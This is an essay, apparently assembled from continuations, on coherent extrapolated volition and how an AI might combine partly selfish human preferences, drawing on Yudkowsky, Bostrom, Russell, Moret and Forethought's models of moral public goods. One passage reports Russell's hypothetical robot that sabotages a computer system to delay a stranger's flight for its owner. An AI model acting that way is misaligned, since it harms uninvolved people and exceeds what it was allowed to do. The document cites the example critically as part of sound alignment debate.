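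He expected to find more agreement than there seems to be now. Some disputes rest on factual mistakes, which more knowledge would correct. He also thought that goodwill adds up while hatred cancels out. Two peoples who hate each other want opposite things, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King both wanted everyone to do well, so their wishes reinforce each other. Most affection is narrower, but one father's hopes for his daughter are compatible with another's unless both daughters want the same job.

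Yudkowsky soon changed his mind about parts of this. Two days after writing the rest of the essay, he added a passage calling it "already obsolete". He had come to see CEV mainly as a way of asking what system people would want to replace it with, not as a permanent government. He worried that his rules about agreement would make it too hard to adopt a better system, so he downgraded them to features that people might later choose. He also said he might drop the whole idea in 2005.

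Yudkowsky kept the idea but became more cautious about it. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement on a reference site he wrote for, presents CEV as a goal for a second advanced AI, after a first one with a narrower task has removed the immediate danger. In a note added in 2023, he wrote that CEV probably wasn't a good thing for humans of ordinary intelligence to attempt, even with a long time to think about it.

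### If most people are selfish

The 2004 essay considers the possibility that only 20% of people would care about being kind, even after extrapolation. The other 80% would be too selfish to vote for their own misery. But they might approve a rule that lets anyone with a computer do whatever they like with it, including creating conscious beings and torturing them. The rule would harm none of the voters, so only those who care about the victims would object.

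Yudkowsky accepted that this could happen but still refused to rule it out in advance. A programmer who adds a push towards compassion has already decided that compassion is good and hatred is bad. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to derive that judgement from people's own wish to be better rather than from the programmer. He gave the same reply to the complaint that other people are too rotten for their wishes to count. Anyone who says this must be comparing them with a better standard, which also came from a human mind.

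This reply shows that some people can imagine being kinder, which hardly anyone denies, but not that most of them want it enough to affect what the AI would do. The surveys of people's wishes to change themselves suggest that many have only a weak wish to be kinder.

Yudkowsky allowed some safeguards. A "Last Judge" could look at the outcome and approve or stop it, but couldn't edit it. If the outcome was terrible, the programmers could abandon the attempt and start from something else, such as a generic human with an initial push towards altruism. He thought three attempts should be the limit, because programmers who kept trying until they liked the answer would be imposing their own wishes.

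Arbital describes a more elaborate check, in which the AI would first work out what everyone's extrapolated wishes recommend, then ask whether the extrapolated selves of the project's contributors find this too horrible to allow. If they do, the AI would try again without the parts of people that would ignore everyone else's welfare if given unchecked power. The contributors' extrapolated selves would then vote again, and if they still said no, the AI would shut down. People who think it is fine to act without regard for others have no good grounds to complain if others leave them out.

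The check would exclude ruthless people, but not people who are only partly selfish. The linear giver described at the start would still be included, because he does care about other people's welfare.

### Why its builders might choose it

Arbital's main argument for CEV is that it is the least selfish, or "least jerky", thing the builders could do with such an AI. If they think volcano lairs are wonderful and have the AI give one to everybody, they aren't being selfish, but they are being unfair to people who don't want a lair. If the AI simply does what people ask, they will hurt themselves with foolish requests. If it follows only the builders and their friends, it is unfair to everyone else. That leaves CEV, which follows everyone's extrapolated wishes where those wishes agree.

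Yudkowsky's essay supports this with a thought experiment about al-Qaeda programmers who are writing a superintelligence and sincerely fear making a mistake. They ask what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew in the same position. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be pointless, because he wouldn't listen. The best advice they can expect him to take, which is also the advice he would give them, is to distrust his present opinions, extrapolate what he would think if he knew more, and include the rest of the world in the extrapolation.

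The argument gives stronger reasons to reject the builders' favourite schemes than to choose CEV. A reader commenting on the Arbital page lists other rules that someone could sincerely call fair, such as giving equal weight to everyone who has ever lived, or weighting people by their present influence. Equal weight for all living people would greatly reduce the influence of nearly every researcher, investor and regulator involved. If the aim is to stop people from fighting over the AI, it is odd to take so much influence from those best placed to fight. The commenter grants that enough wealth would satisfy people who only want happy, normal lives. But many people also have wishes about the rest of the world, and those would still compete for resources.

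### Agreeing, adding and bargaining

An AI could act only on the wishes that people share, add up everyone's wishes, or work out what bargain people would strike. Suppose nine out of ten people each gain 1 unit from the cheap meat that factory farms produce. The tenth, Vera, minds the animals' suffering as much as she would mind losing 30 units.

| What the AI does | The farms | Vera | Each of the other nine |
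|---|---|---|---|
| Acts only on shared wishes | Stay open | No change | No change |
| Adds the wishes | Close | Gains 30 | Loses 1 |
| Finds a bargain in which Vera pays each of the others 2 | Close | Gains 12 | Gains 1 |

If the AI acts only where everyone agrees, nobody can use it against anyone else, but whoever benefits from the present arrangement keeps the benefit. Arbital gives people's choice of pizza topping as an example of a question the AI should leave alone, and doing nothing there is harmless. But if everyone wants more of the galaxy for themselves and the AI therefore does nothing, the galaxy goes to whoever gets there first.

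If the AI adds up everyone's wishes by strength, it closes the farms, because Vera's 30 outweighs the others' 9. If she minded the farms only as much as losing 5, the AI would keep them open. Yudkowsky's first proposal was similar, since he wanted strong wishes to count for more than weak ones, but he also wanted the AI to hesitate when people disagreed.

In the bargain, Vera gets the same result but has to use some of her share of influence over the future to get it. Arbital defends this as fair, because people who want animals protected would be using their share on something they care about, as everyone else does. But the animals' safety then depends on somebody being willing to use influence on their behalf. People can also bargain over things that all of them value a little, which makes agreement much easier.

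What people get from a bargain depends on what happens if they don't reach one. Nick Bostrom has suggested settling disagreements between moral theories with a "parliament" of delegates who negotiate. In one version, a randomly chosen delegate decides the outcome if the talks fail. Thomas Cederborg pointed out a danger in using this for CEV. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want everyone else to suffer, and that for the victims this would be 100 times as bad as a good future is good. If the talks fail, the other 99% face a 99% chance of a good future, worth +1, and a 1% chance of suffering, worth −100, which averages −0.01. An outcome worth 0 would be better for them, so they should agree to let the 1% have the entire future in return for a promise not to hurt them. Yudkowsky accepted the objection in his 2023 note.

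An ordinary selfish person doesn't gain from hurting anyone, so he has no such power. But he may do better than a kind person if he is willing to threaten harm. A bargaining rule therefore has to limit what people can threaten as well as what they can own.

### Adding up partly selfish wishes

Suppose ten people each give their own welfare a weight of 1, each other person's welfare 0.1, and each animal's welfare 0.001. An AI that followed their wishes by adding these weights would give each person's welfare a total weight of 1.9, with 1 from that person and 0.1 from each of the other nine. Each animal's welfare would get 0.001 from each of the ten people, for a total of 0.01. The AI would therefore count a unit of welfare for a person 190 times as much as a unit for an animal.

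With *n* people, the ratio is

(1 + 0.1(*n* − 1)) / (0.001*n*) = 100 + 900/*n*.

The ratio is 109 for a hundred people and almost exactly 100 for eight billion. In a large population, the extra weight that people give themselves hardly affects the ratio, so it approaches the weight they give a stranger divided by the weight they give an animal.

The AI values all ten people equally, even though each values himself ten times as much as any of the others, because each gets that extra weight from exactly one person, himself. Their selfishness therefore cancels out, but their low concern for animals doesn't, because no one gives any animal extra weight. This is also why the selfish majority in Yudkowsky's example could vote for a rule that let them torture the minds they created.

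If people cared less about strangers, the AI would treat animals better relative to humans. With a weight of 0.01 on strangers instead of 0.1, the human-to-animal ratio for a large population would fall from 100 to 10. It would fall because people get less support from one another, and animals would be no better off.

There is a good theoretical reason for an AI to combine people's preferences by adding their utilities. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that the combined utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities if everyone's preferences over risky prospects satisfy the usual conditions for rational choice, the combined preferences satisfy them too, and the combined preferences are indifferent between two prospects whenever everyone is. But the theorem doesn't determine how much weight each person gets, and it applies whether people's preferences concern themselves or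 others.

*A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013), a LessWrong post, objects to CEV on the basis of Arrow's theorem, which holds that no method of combining people's rankings can meet four reasonable fairness conditions and always produce a consistent ranking. Ehud Kalai and David Schmeidler extended this result in 1977 to methods that also use information about how strongly people prefer things. In the comments, Yudkowsky asks what goes wrong if we just add everyone's utilities. Other readers reply that Kalai and Schmeidler treat two utility functions as the same if they differ only in scale. If we can compare the strength of different people's wishes, the 1977 result doesn't apply.

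When Ana values something at 5 and Ben values it at 50, he may care ten times as much or just use bigger numbers. Setting everyone's weight on his own welfare to 1, as in the sum above, makes the large assumption that this problem has been solved. One of Yudkowsky's suggestions is to imagine an auction in which everyone has the same amount of money to spend, so nobody gets a larger say by having more intense wishes.

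However, selfishness cancels fully only when people are equally selfish. When they aren't, an equal budget can reward it. Suppose each of the ten people has a budget of 1. Nine are perfect altruists who divide theirs equally among all ten, themselves included, while the tenth spends all of his on himself. Everyone gets 0.9 from the altruists, but the selfish man also gets 1 from himself, for a total of 1.9. He ends up with more than twice the weight of any altruist because he was the only one who didn't share.

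### Should wishes about other people count?

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected in 1977 to adding up wishes about other people. He distinguished personal preferences about what someone gets for himself from external preferences about what others get. Suppose a town is choosing between a swimming pool and a theatre, and some people who never swim want the pool because they admire athletes. If the town counts the admirers' preferences, each swimmer's interests count once through his own preference and again through theirs. Dworkin called this double counting, and thought it undermined the claim that adding preferences treats people as equals.

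The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied in 1979 that nobody gets counted twice. The swimmer and the admirer each have one preference, so a town that ignored the admirer's would not be counting him at all. Hart is right about the number of preferences, but Dworkin's worry is about how much weight each person's interests receive. The example of the selfish man who ended up with 1.9 shows that this worry can be justified.

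Dropping every wish about others would fix this, since each person would then have a weight of 1. But it would also reduce the animals' weight from 0.01 to zero, because they count only through people's wishes for them. An AI could instead keep people's wishes about animals and ignore only their wishes about one another. Each person would then have a weight of 1 and each animal a weight of 0.001*n*, so the two would be equal if there were a thousand people. With eight billion people, each animal would have eight million times the weight of a person. No simple rule about which wishes to drop seems to give a sensible answer for beings whose own wishes aren't counted.

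The political theorist Robert Goodin defended a more selective filter in a 1986 essay on "laundering" preferences. He argued that we satisfy people's preferences partly out of respect for them, so satisfying preferences that show contempt for others would be self-defeating. He also noted that people often have preferences they would rather not have. This point is close to Yudkowsky's condition that the AI should extrapolate only the desires a person would want it to consider.

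In *Human Compatible* (2019), the AI researcher Stuart Russell describes such wishes with a formula like the one for the linear giver. Alice's utility is her own welfare plus *c* times Bob's, where *c* is positive if she cares about him and negative if she enjoys his misfortune. Russell agrees with Harsanyi that sadism and malice should count for nothing, and would have an AI ignore negative values of *c*.

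This might be necessary because the sum can give an unpopular person's welfare a negative weight. Suppose one man gives his own welfare a weight of 1 and everyone else gives it −0.01. If there are more than a hundred other people, the total is negative, and the AI would use resources to make him worse off. Yudkowsky's idea that hatred cancels out is plausible when two groups hate each other about equally, but not when a large group hates a small one.

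Russell is less sure what an AI should do about envy and pride, because so much of what people strive for depends on comparison with others. If Alice minds being behind Bob, a gain for him bothers her just as it would if she disliked him slightly. But like the students who gave up money so that a better-off stranger would get less, she may have no wish to hurt anyone. If an AI simply added up everyone's wishes, Alice's wish to be ahead of Bob would offset his wish to be ahead of her. An AI that acted for Alice alone would still have to decide whether to help her get ahead.

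### Should animals have wishes in the count?

Brian Tomasik, a writer who cares above all about preventing suffering, rejected coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) before he softened his view. In *CEV*, he argued that nobody would ever build it, because an army or company that created such an AI would build its own values into it. He also thought the choice of whose minds to include was arbitrary, and that whoever made that choice was already imposing values on the result.

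Tomasik's main objection was that humanity's values aren't his. Some people want to spread life through the universe however much it suffers, and others want to keep wild nature exactly as it is. He hoped that learning more would change some of their minds, but he noted that people who have thought long and carefully about abortion still disagree. He wondered whether a universe that a runaway AI had filled with paperclips might contain less suffering than one shaped by humanity's extrapolated wishes. Most of the people who want to spread life or preserve nature aren't selfish. Someone who loves wilderness for its own sake may give up a great deal to protect it, and the animals there may suffer as a result.

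One reader replied that wishes for others to be tortured would be outweighed, since the victims mind the torture far more than anyone else values it. That is a good reply when the victims' own wishes are counted, but it doesn't apply to animals, whose wishes CEV leaves out.

In 2013 and 2014, Tomasik became more sympathetic to at least the spirit of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). He still worried about the conclusions CEV might produce and doubted that anyone would implement it in its pure form. But he had come to think that cooperating means accepting less than everything you want so that you don't end up with nothing.

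*Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* (Moret, 2023) proposes a "sentientist" version of CEV, in which the AI would extrapolate the wishes of every being that might be able to feel, including animals and any digital minds that people create. Moret compares ordinary CEV with a version that extrapolates only men's wishes. Even if men would probably be fair to women after enough thought, nobody would want women to depend on that fairness. Animals are in a worse position, because humans already make them suffer in enormous numbers for taste.

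Arbital gives several reasons for leaving animals out. We might be wrong that they matter, an extrapolated animal might want very strange things, and if people ought to care about animals, their extrapolated selves will do so. But it concedes that similar arguments would let the builders leave out everyone except themselves. The remaining reason is that animals can't withdraw their support from the project or get angry about it. This may be a good reason for a builder who needs allies, but it has nothing to do with whether animals matter. Moret answers that a being should be included if there is a realistic chance it can suffer, since harming it would be wrong if it can.

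But including animals may change less than it seems to. In the following table, the weights are the same as before, and animals care only about themselves.

| Whose wishes the AI adds | 10 people | 1,000 people | 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's, including those about others | 190 to 1 | 101 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
| People's and animals', including those about others | 1.9 to 1 | 50 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
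| People's and animals', each about itself only | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

The ratios compare a person's weight with an animal's. The animal's own wish greatly affects the ratio when there are ten people, but has almost no effect when there are eight billion, because each person then has the support of billions of others who prefer people to animals. Moret's proposal would help animals much more if the AI ignored wishes about others, or if animals came to care about one another after extrapolation, though nobody can predict whether they would.

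Moret also has the AI count only the wishes of minds that already exist, adding new minds once they come into existence. If it counted the wishes of every mind its actions would create, it could satisfy wishes by filling the world with digital minds that are very easy to please. Moret thinks existing beings would foresee the effects of creating billions of new minds whose wishes count, and would avoid it. That seems likely if they act together, but a person who wants more influence for his own views would still have a reason to copy himself.

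### Aiming at what is right

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considers giving an AI the goal of doing what is morally right and letting it work out what that is. If Singer's strong principle is correct, such an AI would act on it even though hardly anyone does. This goal would also avoid the problem of deciding whose wishes count, because the answer would be part of morality.

Bostrom saw two difficulties. There may be no fact about what is right, or the phrase may be too imprecise to act on. And if there is such a fact, people might hate the result, because the right thing could be to convert all available matter, including us, into whatever produces the most pleasure.

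He therefore suggested a weaker goal, that the AI do what humanity's extrapolated wishes favour among morally permissible actions. If morality permits people to favour themselves to some extent, as Scheffler thinks, the AI could leave them a good deal for their own projects. But if Singer is right, very little would be permissible, and the weaker goal would be almost as demanding as the stronger one.

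Bostrom admitted that he would be inclined to keep the Milky Way for humanity even if it were right to turn everything into pleasure. About a hundred billion other galaxies would still go to that purpose, so almost nothing would be lost by limiting altruism in this way. This suggests that an AI might satisfy both selfish and impartial wishes very well by giving each even a modest share of a large enough universe.

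### Recent critics

Most recent papers on what values AI should have don't follow CEV. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) objects to the assumption that humanity has a hidden goal for an AI to discover, and considers CEV the purest example of that assumption. On this view, it is wishful thinking to expect that enough argument would show a religious fundamentalist and an atheist that they had always wanted the same thing. CEV doesn't strictly require full agreement, since both could want to avoid extinction while still disagreeing about God. But the less people would agree on, the less the AI would do for anyone whose wishes weren't counted.

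*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) argues for aligning AI to an explicit "moral graph" built by asking people what they care about. Auditors can check this target and trace bad behaviour to its source, and it is harder for anyone with money or clever rhetoric to manipulate. By contrast, nobody could check a superintelligence's claim about what people would want after a million years of thought. The drawback of the moral graph is that people's answers will contain the current limits on their altruism, including any they would give up on reflection.

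Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue against aligning AI with people's combined preferences at all, because even widely shared preferences can do great damage. They report that about 30% of adults worldwide think raising a child properly requires physical punishment. They want every AI to meet fixed standards of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, whatever people prefer. CEV doesn't meet this demand because it still makes human wishes the final test. If idealised people approved of well-meant lies, an AI that followed CEV would tell such lies.

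Kazeev and Phan's standards would prevent an AI from lying or breaking the law for a selfish user, but they wouldn't make it generous. An honest and competent adviser can help a rich man keep as much of his money as the law allows. Kazeev and Phan leave most conflicts of values above that minimum to the people concerned, presumably including how much to give to strangers.

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, want AI to help people flourish, with individuals and communities deciding what flourishing means. They favour many centres of oversight over one system that acts for everyone. A user could ask an AI to hold her to her own higher standards, such as giving away a tenth of her income. This respects her choice but works only for people who already want to be kinder.

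### Should an AI be kinder than the people it serves?

Russell gives a practical reason against building an AI that helps whoever needs it most. He imagines Harriet coming home hungry and her household robot telling her to make her own dinner, because people in Somalia need its help more urgently. Nobody would buy such a robot, so it wouldn't help anyone in Somalia either. But he also describes a robot that is loyal only to its owner. When a meeting clashes with her wedding anniversary, it causes a computer fault to delay the other person's plane. An AI that cared only about its owner would be worse than most owners, who wouldn't do this to the other passengers.

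According to Moret, Russell makes a similar point about animals. People already care about animals to some extent, so an AI that follows their preferences will too. It would be hard to justify building one that cares about animals more than people do. An animal advocate could answer that it would have been just as hard to justify an AI that cared more about slaves than slave owners did.

The political reason is stronger, because the builders would have to decide what counts as kinder. Yudkowsky rejected the idea of giving extra weight to people who are wise or kind, since whoever defined those words would in effect rule the world. Tomasik and someone who wants to fill space with wildlife could both claim to be more altruistic than average, yet each would consider the future the other wants a disaster. People who expected an AI to take their resources for a cause they don't share would also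 have a strong reason to stop it or to build their own first.

Whether the AI would be kinder than people depends on whom it is compared with, though. An AI that adds everyone's wishes is kinder than any of the ten people in the example, since it values them all equally and none of them does. As the population grows, its 100 to 1 ratio between people and animals approaches the ratio each person already applies when choosing between a stranger and an animal. Such an AI would be as fair between people as Singer could want, but no more generous to animals than people are when their own interests aren't at stake.

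An AI could also refuse to do some things without being more generous than the people it serves. Yudkowsky thought the programmers had no right to steer humanity towards their own ideals, but he insisted that they could decline to take part. He wouldn't help people do certain things even if everyone wanted them, and he thought CEV should be able to refuse as well. An AI that took a tenth of everyone's wealth for animals against their considered wishes would be imposing somebody's ideals on them, but if it refused to create minds for people to torture, they would lose very little and most of them would probably not object.

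## Could partly selfish people agree to fund what they all value a little?

If people would agree to give up more together than any of them would give alone, an AI serving them could do a lot of good without being kinder than they are. The economist Milton Friedman, though a critic of big government, thought this was possible. In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), he wrote that poverty distressed him and that he benefited when it fell, but that he benefited equally whoever paid. People might therefore all be willing to help the poor "provided everyone else did", and give much less without that assurance.

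In a small town, neighbours can press one another to contribute. Friedman thought this was much harder in a large, impersonal society, so he accepted, with regret, that the government should tax people to guarantee everyone a minimum standard of living. He saw no way to set that minimum except by how much tax most people were willing to impose on themselves.

Economists call something a public good if people benefit from it whether or not they helped pay for it, as with a lighthouse. People who benefit but let others pay are free-riding. A moral public good is something many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to extreme poverty or factory farming, and they get what they want no matter who pays for it.

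### Nobles and peasants

In the blog post *Moral public goods*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2020) gives the example of a kingdom with a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants, and doubling anyone's income does the same amount of good. Each noble cares about himself as much as about all the peasants put together, or a million times as much as about any one of them.

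In a hypothetical kingdom with a thousand nobles, a coin is worth 10,000 times as much to a peasant as to a noble, but each noble cares a million times less about a peasant than about himself. Giving a coin to a peasant is therefore worth only a hundredth as much to him as keeping it, so he won't donate. But he supports a tax that takes one coin from every noble and gives it to the peasants, because he loses one coin while the thousand coins the peasants receive are worth ten coins to him.

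Christiano is right that the nobles would prefer a 90% tax, shared out equally, to no tax, but they would prefer it only slightly. By his own reasoning, raising the tax further stops being worthwhile for them once nobles and peasants have about the same total income, which happens at a rate of about 45%. That fits his conclusion that the argument supports redistributing about half of income, not 99%. The calculation also assumes that the nobles would earn the same amount at any tax rate.

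One reader of *Moral public goods* objected that the nobles are just charitable enough to support the tax but not charitable enough to give on their own, and that real people may not be like this. But the example works for a wide range of numbers. A noble would support the tax but not give on his own if he cared about a peasant anywhere between a ten-thousandth and a ten-millionth as much as about himself. The top of that range is a thousand times the bottom because there are a thousand nobles, so a larger group of taxpayers would widen it.

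### A million galaxies

In Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026), Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor apply the idea to a far richer society. In their example, a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each person can fill it with simulated copies of themselves or with something everybody values, such as civilisations of happy people. Each values a galaxy of their own copies a thousand times as much as a galaxy of the shared good, and cares almost nothing for other people's copies.

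If they act separately, everyone makes copies, which is worth 1 to each of them. If they all fund the shared good instead, each gets a million galaxies of something worth 0.001 per galaxy, or 1,000 in total. Everyone is then a thousand times better off by their own standards, without having become less selfish.

But each of them could do slightly better by breaking the agreement. A man who makes copies of himself while the other 999,999 people fund the shared good gets 999.999 from their galaxies and 1 from his own, or 1,000.999 altogether. If everyone reasons like this, they all end up with 1 again.

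The gain also depends on how many people take part. A thousand people with these preferences would only break even, and a hundred would be worse off than if each had made copies.

### How this differs from other moral trades

People can also trade when their moral aims differ. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines a contest between people who want to preserve wild ecosystems and people who want to end the suffering of wild animals. If each side values winning everything at 100 and has an even chance of doing so, its expected value is 50. They could instead agree to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with insects and others that those who want to preserve ecosystems care about least, which might guarantee each side an outcome worth about 60.

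Gains of this kind are usually modest. Suppose one galaxy owner wants pleasure and another wants freedom, and each values every extra galaxy as much as the last. Even if they could design a society almost perfect by both standards, each would get only two good galaxies instead of one. For a hundredfold gain, they would need a society nearly ideal on a hundred different views. A group that already shares a goal doesn't have this problem, because everyone can fund the same thing.

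Opponents may share a goal too. In 2008, the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that charities on opposite sides of the gun-control debate could take some of the money they would spend offsetting each other and give it to a cause they both support, such as aid to poor countries. Tomasik hadn't heard of any organisation that arranged this. He suggests that each side may overrate its own effectiveness, and that some donors may care more about showing which side they are on than about changing policy.

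### One ruler or ten billion people

Forethought's second model adds ordinary needs. Each person's utility is

u = √*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10⁻¹²)*g*,

where *x* is what he spends on basics such as food and housing, *y* is what he spends on copies of himself, and *g* is what everyone together spends on the shared good. The first two terms match the formula for the satiable giver, except that the second now covers copies of himself instead of help for others. The world has $100 trillion to spend.

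| Who decides | Basics | Copies | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people, separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people, together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Like the satiable giver, the ruler keeps the first $400 for his own needs. After that, a dollar he spends on copies always adds 0.025, while a dollar he spends on the shared good adds five trillionths, so he never funds the shared good, however rich he is.

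When ten billion people have $10,000 each and act separately, each faces the same choice. Each spends $400 on basics and $9,600 on copies, so dividing the ruler's wealth hasn't helped the shared good.

If they act together, each dollar a person gives to the shared good comes with a dollar from each of the others, so it adds ten billion times five trillionths, or 0.05, to his utility. That is twice what a dollar spent on copies adds, so he stops making copies. He also cuts his spending on basics to $100, because each dollar beyond that adds less than 0.05. His utility rises from 260 to 505.

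Forethought concludes that people's shared goals may matter more than how altruistic they are, provided everyone cares at least a little. In the model, this holds only if people care enough to pass a threshold. If they cared ten times as much about the shared good, spending on it would rise from 99% of all wealth to 99.99%. But if they cared less than half as much, it would fall to zero, because each person would get more value from buying copies, even with ten billion people paying for the shared good. Forethought thinks people may well value their private goods a few thousand or a few million times as much as shared ones, and that a ratio of a few billion is possible. Nobody has measured this ratio, and the model's results depend heavily on it.

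### When acting together doesn't help

The result also depends on the shape of people's preferences. Suppose 1,000 units of wealth belong either to one person or to ten people with 100 each. The table shows the total they would spend on a shared good. The first three rows use the givers described at the start. The fourth uses someone who wants exactly 50 units for himself and gives away anything beyond that. He values a unit of the shared good one-twentieth as much as a unit for himself.

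| Type of person | One person | Ten separately | Ten together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear giver | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Satiable giver | 600 | 0 | 960 |
| Fixed-share giver | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Wants exactly 50 units | 950 | 500 | 500 |

Spreading wealth among ten satiable givers who can't coordinate reduces total giving, because each must meet his own needs first. Acting together more than makes up for this except in the last row, where the shared good isn't worth giving up any of the 50 units each person keeps, even with all ten contributing. There, one rich person gives more than the ten would under any arrangement. The difference matters less as wealth grows, because with a million units instead of a thousand, the ten would still keep only 500 between them.

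The fixed-share giver is a bigger problem, because he ignores the enormous discount from acting together. Forethought notes that someone with these preferences cares about how much he contributes, not how much of the good exists, so it isn't really a public good for him. If ten such people cared about the total instead and acted separately, together they would spend only about 11 units, because each would rely on the others. An agreement would bring them back up to 100, but no further.

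Forethought accepts that people today behave much like fixed-share givers, which fits the earlier experiments on matched donations. How people respond to a match that cuts the price of giving to a quarter may not predict how they would respond if the price fell to a millionth. But those experiments are evidence of how donors behave, while the case for linear preferences is mostly theoretical and relies largely on the argument from abundance.

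An agreement also requires goals that partly overlap, since people who all wanted the same thing would fund it without a deal, and people with nothing in common would have no deal to make. People whose goals partly overlap may still agree on something narrower than the good of everyone. Forethought gives the example of a nationalist who values a unit of benefit to his nation at 0.01 and a unit of the universally shared good at 0.0001. Joining a billion fellow nationalists gives him 10 million units of value for each unit he gives up, while joining all ten billion people gives him only 1 million, so he does better by funding his nation. People's preference for their own group could therefore limit what they agree to fund even if free-riding disappeared.

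### Why a contract may not be enough

One way to stop free-riding is an assurance contract, which commits people to pay only if enough others sign. If the contract requires everyone to sign, nobody can free-ride, but one stubborn or confused person can block it. A lower threshold, such as 90%, avoids this but lets people hold out in the hope that enough others will sign.

Forethought considers a thousand people who each value a dollar spent on the shared good at one cent, and a contract that takes effect only if at least 900 of them sign. If exactly 900 sign, each signer pays $1 and gets $9 worth of the good, a gain of $8. But one person's signature decides whether the contract takes effect only if exactly 899 others sign. If 900 or more others sign, the good is funded without her and she has wasted her dollar. So she should sign only if the chance that exactly 899 others sign is more than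 an eighth of the chance that at least 900 do. When everyone reasons this way, the only equilibrium in which anyone signs has each person signing with a probability of about 89.5%, and the contract succeeds about a third of the time.

With 100 million people, one person's signature decides the result only about once in 7,500 times, even if everyone signs with a probability of exactly 90%. Suppose each person values a dollar of the shared good at a thousandth of a cent, so that success is worth $900 to each of them. For a person deciding whether to sign, a one-in-7,500 chance of securing $900 is worth about 12 cents, but there is a roughly even chance that she pays $1 without changing the result, so signing isn't worth it for her. Forethought finds that the contract goes through only 0.001% of the time, although everyone would gain hundreds of dollars if it did.

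A large population can still agree to fund a shared good if each person values it enough. If the same people valued a dollar of the good at a tenth of a cent, success would be worth $90,000 to each of them and the contract would go through 99% of the time. But as a group grows, the benefit to each person has to grow too, or the contract fails.

Other voluntary schemes have similar problems. A sponsor can pay signers a small sum if the contract fails, but people may still refuse to sign in the hope that it will succeed without them. Donation matching needs someone to provide the matching money. Tatsuyoshi Saijo and Takehiko Yamato proved in 2010 that, for some kinds of one-off scheme, no design can guarantee that everyone will choose to contribute to a good that non-payers also enjoy. Schemes with several rounds, in which people see who has already paid, may do better, but Forethought has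 studied them less.

If future technology let people alter their own desires, it could also create a new way to free-ride. Someone who expected a deal might remove his concern for the shared good. The organisers would then leave him out because he had no reason to sign, and he would keep his money while others paid for what he used to want. If everyone did the same, there would be no deal, and nobody would regret it because nobody would still care. The organisers could promise to include everyone who had ever cared, but they would have to do so before people changed themselves.

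### Taxes

Forethought therefore prefers taxation. It wants power spread widely, so that many people gain from each contribution, but it also wants one government, or a few, that can tax everyone for the shared goods they vote for. It expects less from social pressure, which works best in communities of hundreds or thousands of people and can enforce pointless norms as easily as useful ones.

A tax also takes money from people who don't care about the good at all. Christiano admits this and isn't much troubled if the most selfish people lose a little. Friedman, who proposed cash payments to people with low incomes, worried more. He feared that a majority might vote itself benefits at the expense of an unwilling minority, and saw no protection except voters' self-restraint. In Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Friedman on Philanthropy*, Adam Meyerson treats the argument as an exception for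 causes with nearly universal support, since it could otherwise justify public funding for much of what charities do now.

Governments can already tax people for moral public goods, so their budgets are some evidence of how much people want them. They spend far more on their own citizens than on foreign aid. This could be because voters care very little about foreigners, or because countries, like individuals, can free-ride on one another. Christiano suggests that if people in rich countries cared equally about themselves, their country and the world, each country acting alone might send 10% of its redistribution abroad, although everyone would prefer a joint commitment to send 50%. A sceptical reader replied that governments have made far more effort to coordinate on pollution and arms control than on aid, then conceded that he had forgotten the World Bank. His comparison still suggests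 that the wish to help foreigners is weak, since countries do cooperate on things they want badly enough.

### Threats and bad goals

Anyone who will pay to prevent something can be extorted. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Rob Wiblin raised the case of people who pay farmers to close factory farms. Someone could then threaten to open the worst farm imaginable unless they paid him too, and they might not be able to tell whether he would have opened it anyway. MacAskill called such extortion his "biggest worry" about widely shared power and trade.

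A group that can pool its money is a more attractive target for threats. Forethought doesn't think coordination would leave the group worse off overall by its own standards, but it sees a greater risk for people who care mainly about preventing suffering. In an earlier Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse write that people with good values may be less willing to make threats, and so could lose most of their resources even if nobody carried out a threat. If people did carry out threats, a small share of resources spent on causing suffering could outweigh much of the good done with the rest. Forethought has no worked-out solution, so its optimism about trade depends partly on somebody finding one.

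People could also agree on something bad. They might all want to punish wrongdoers far too harshly, or to leave large parts of space as nature reserves. Forethought would rather people spent the money on themselves than on either goal, but it doesn't expect such goals to dominate, because most people's values don't directly oppose one another. That is less reassuring for beings who take no part in the agreement. If only humans coordinate and they especially value minds like their own, they may fill galaxies with happy humans even if other kinds of mind could be happier with the same resources. Acting together multiplies the effect of people's preference for humans as much as the effect of any concern they have for animals.

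### Cooperating with distant strangers

Forethought also proposes evidential cooperation in large worlds, a way to avoid free-riding without a government. It assumes that reality contains vast numbers of other decision-makers, beyond our reach, who reason much as we do and share some of our goals. It also assumes evidential decision theory, under which people should judge a choice partly by what it tells them about things they can't influence. A ruler who spends a dollar on copies of himself learns that many distant rulers are probably making copies of themselves, which is worth nothing to him. If he funds a shared good instead, he learns that they are probably funding it too, which he values. He can't expect them to contribute if he doesn't, so even a selfish dictator might do so. But many philosophers reject this decision theory, and Forethought's researchers disagree about how large the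 effect would be.

### Would CEV stop people free-riding?

Forethought doesn't apply its models to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), but the models suggest that an AI acting for everyone at once could remove much of the free-riding. In the example of the million galaxies, people free-ride because each owner decides separately. An AI that controlled every galaxy wouldn't need anyone to sign a contract or trust the others to keep it. If it added up people's wishes, a galaxy of one man's copies would count for 1, while a galaxy of the shared good would count for 0.001 from each of a million people, or 1,000. A stricter AI that acted only where everyone agreed could reach the same result, because every owner would rather have all the galaxies go to the shared good than have each galaxy go to its owner's copies.

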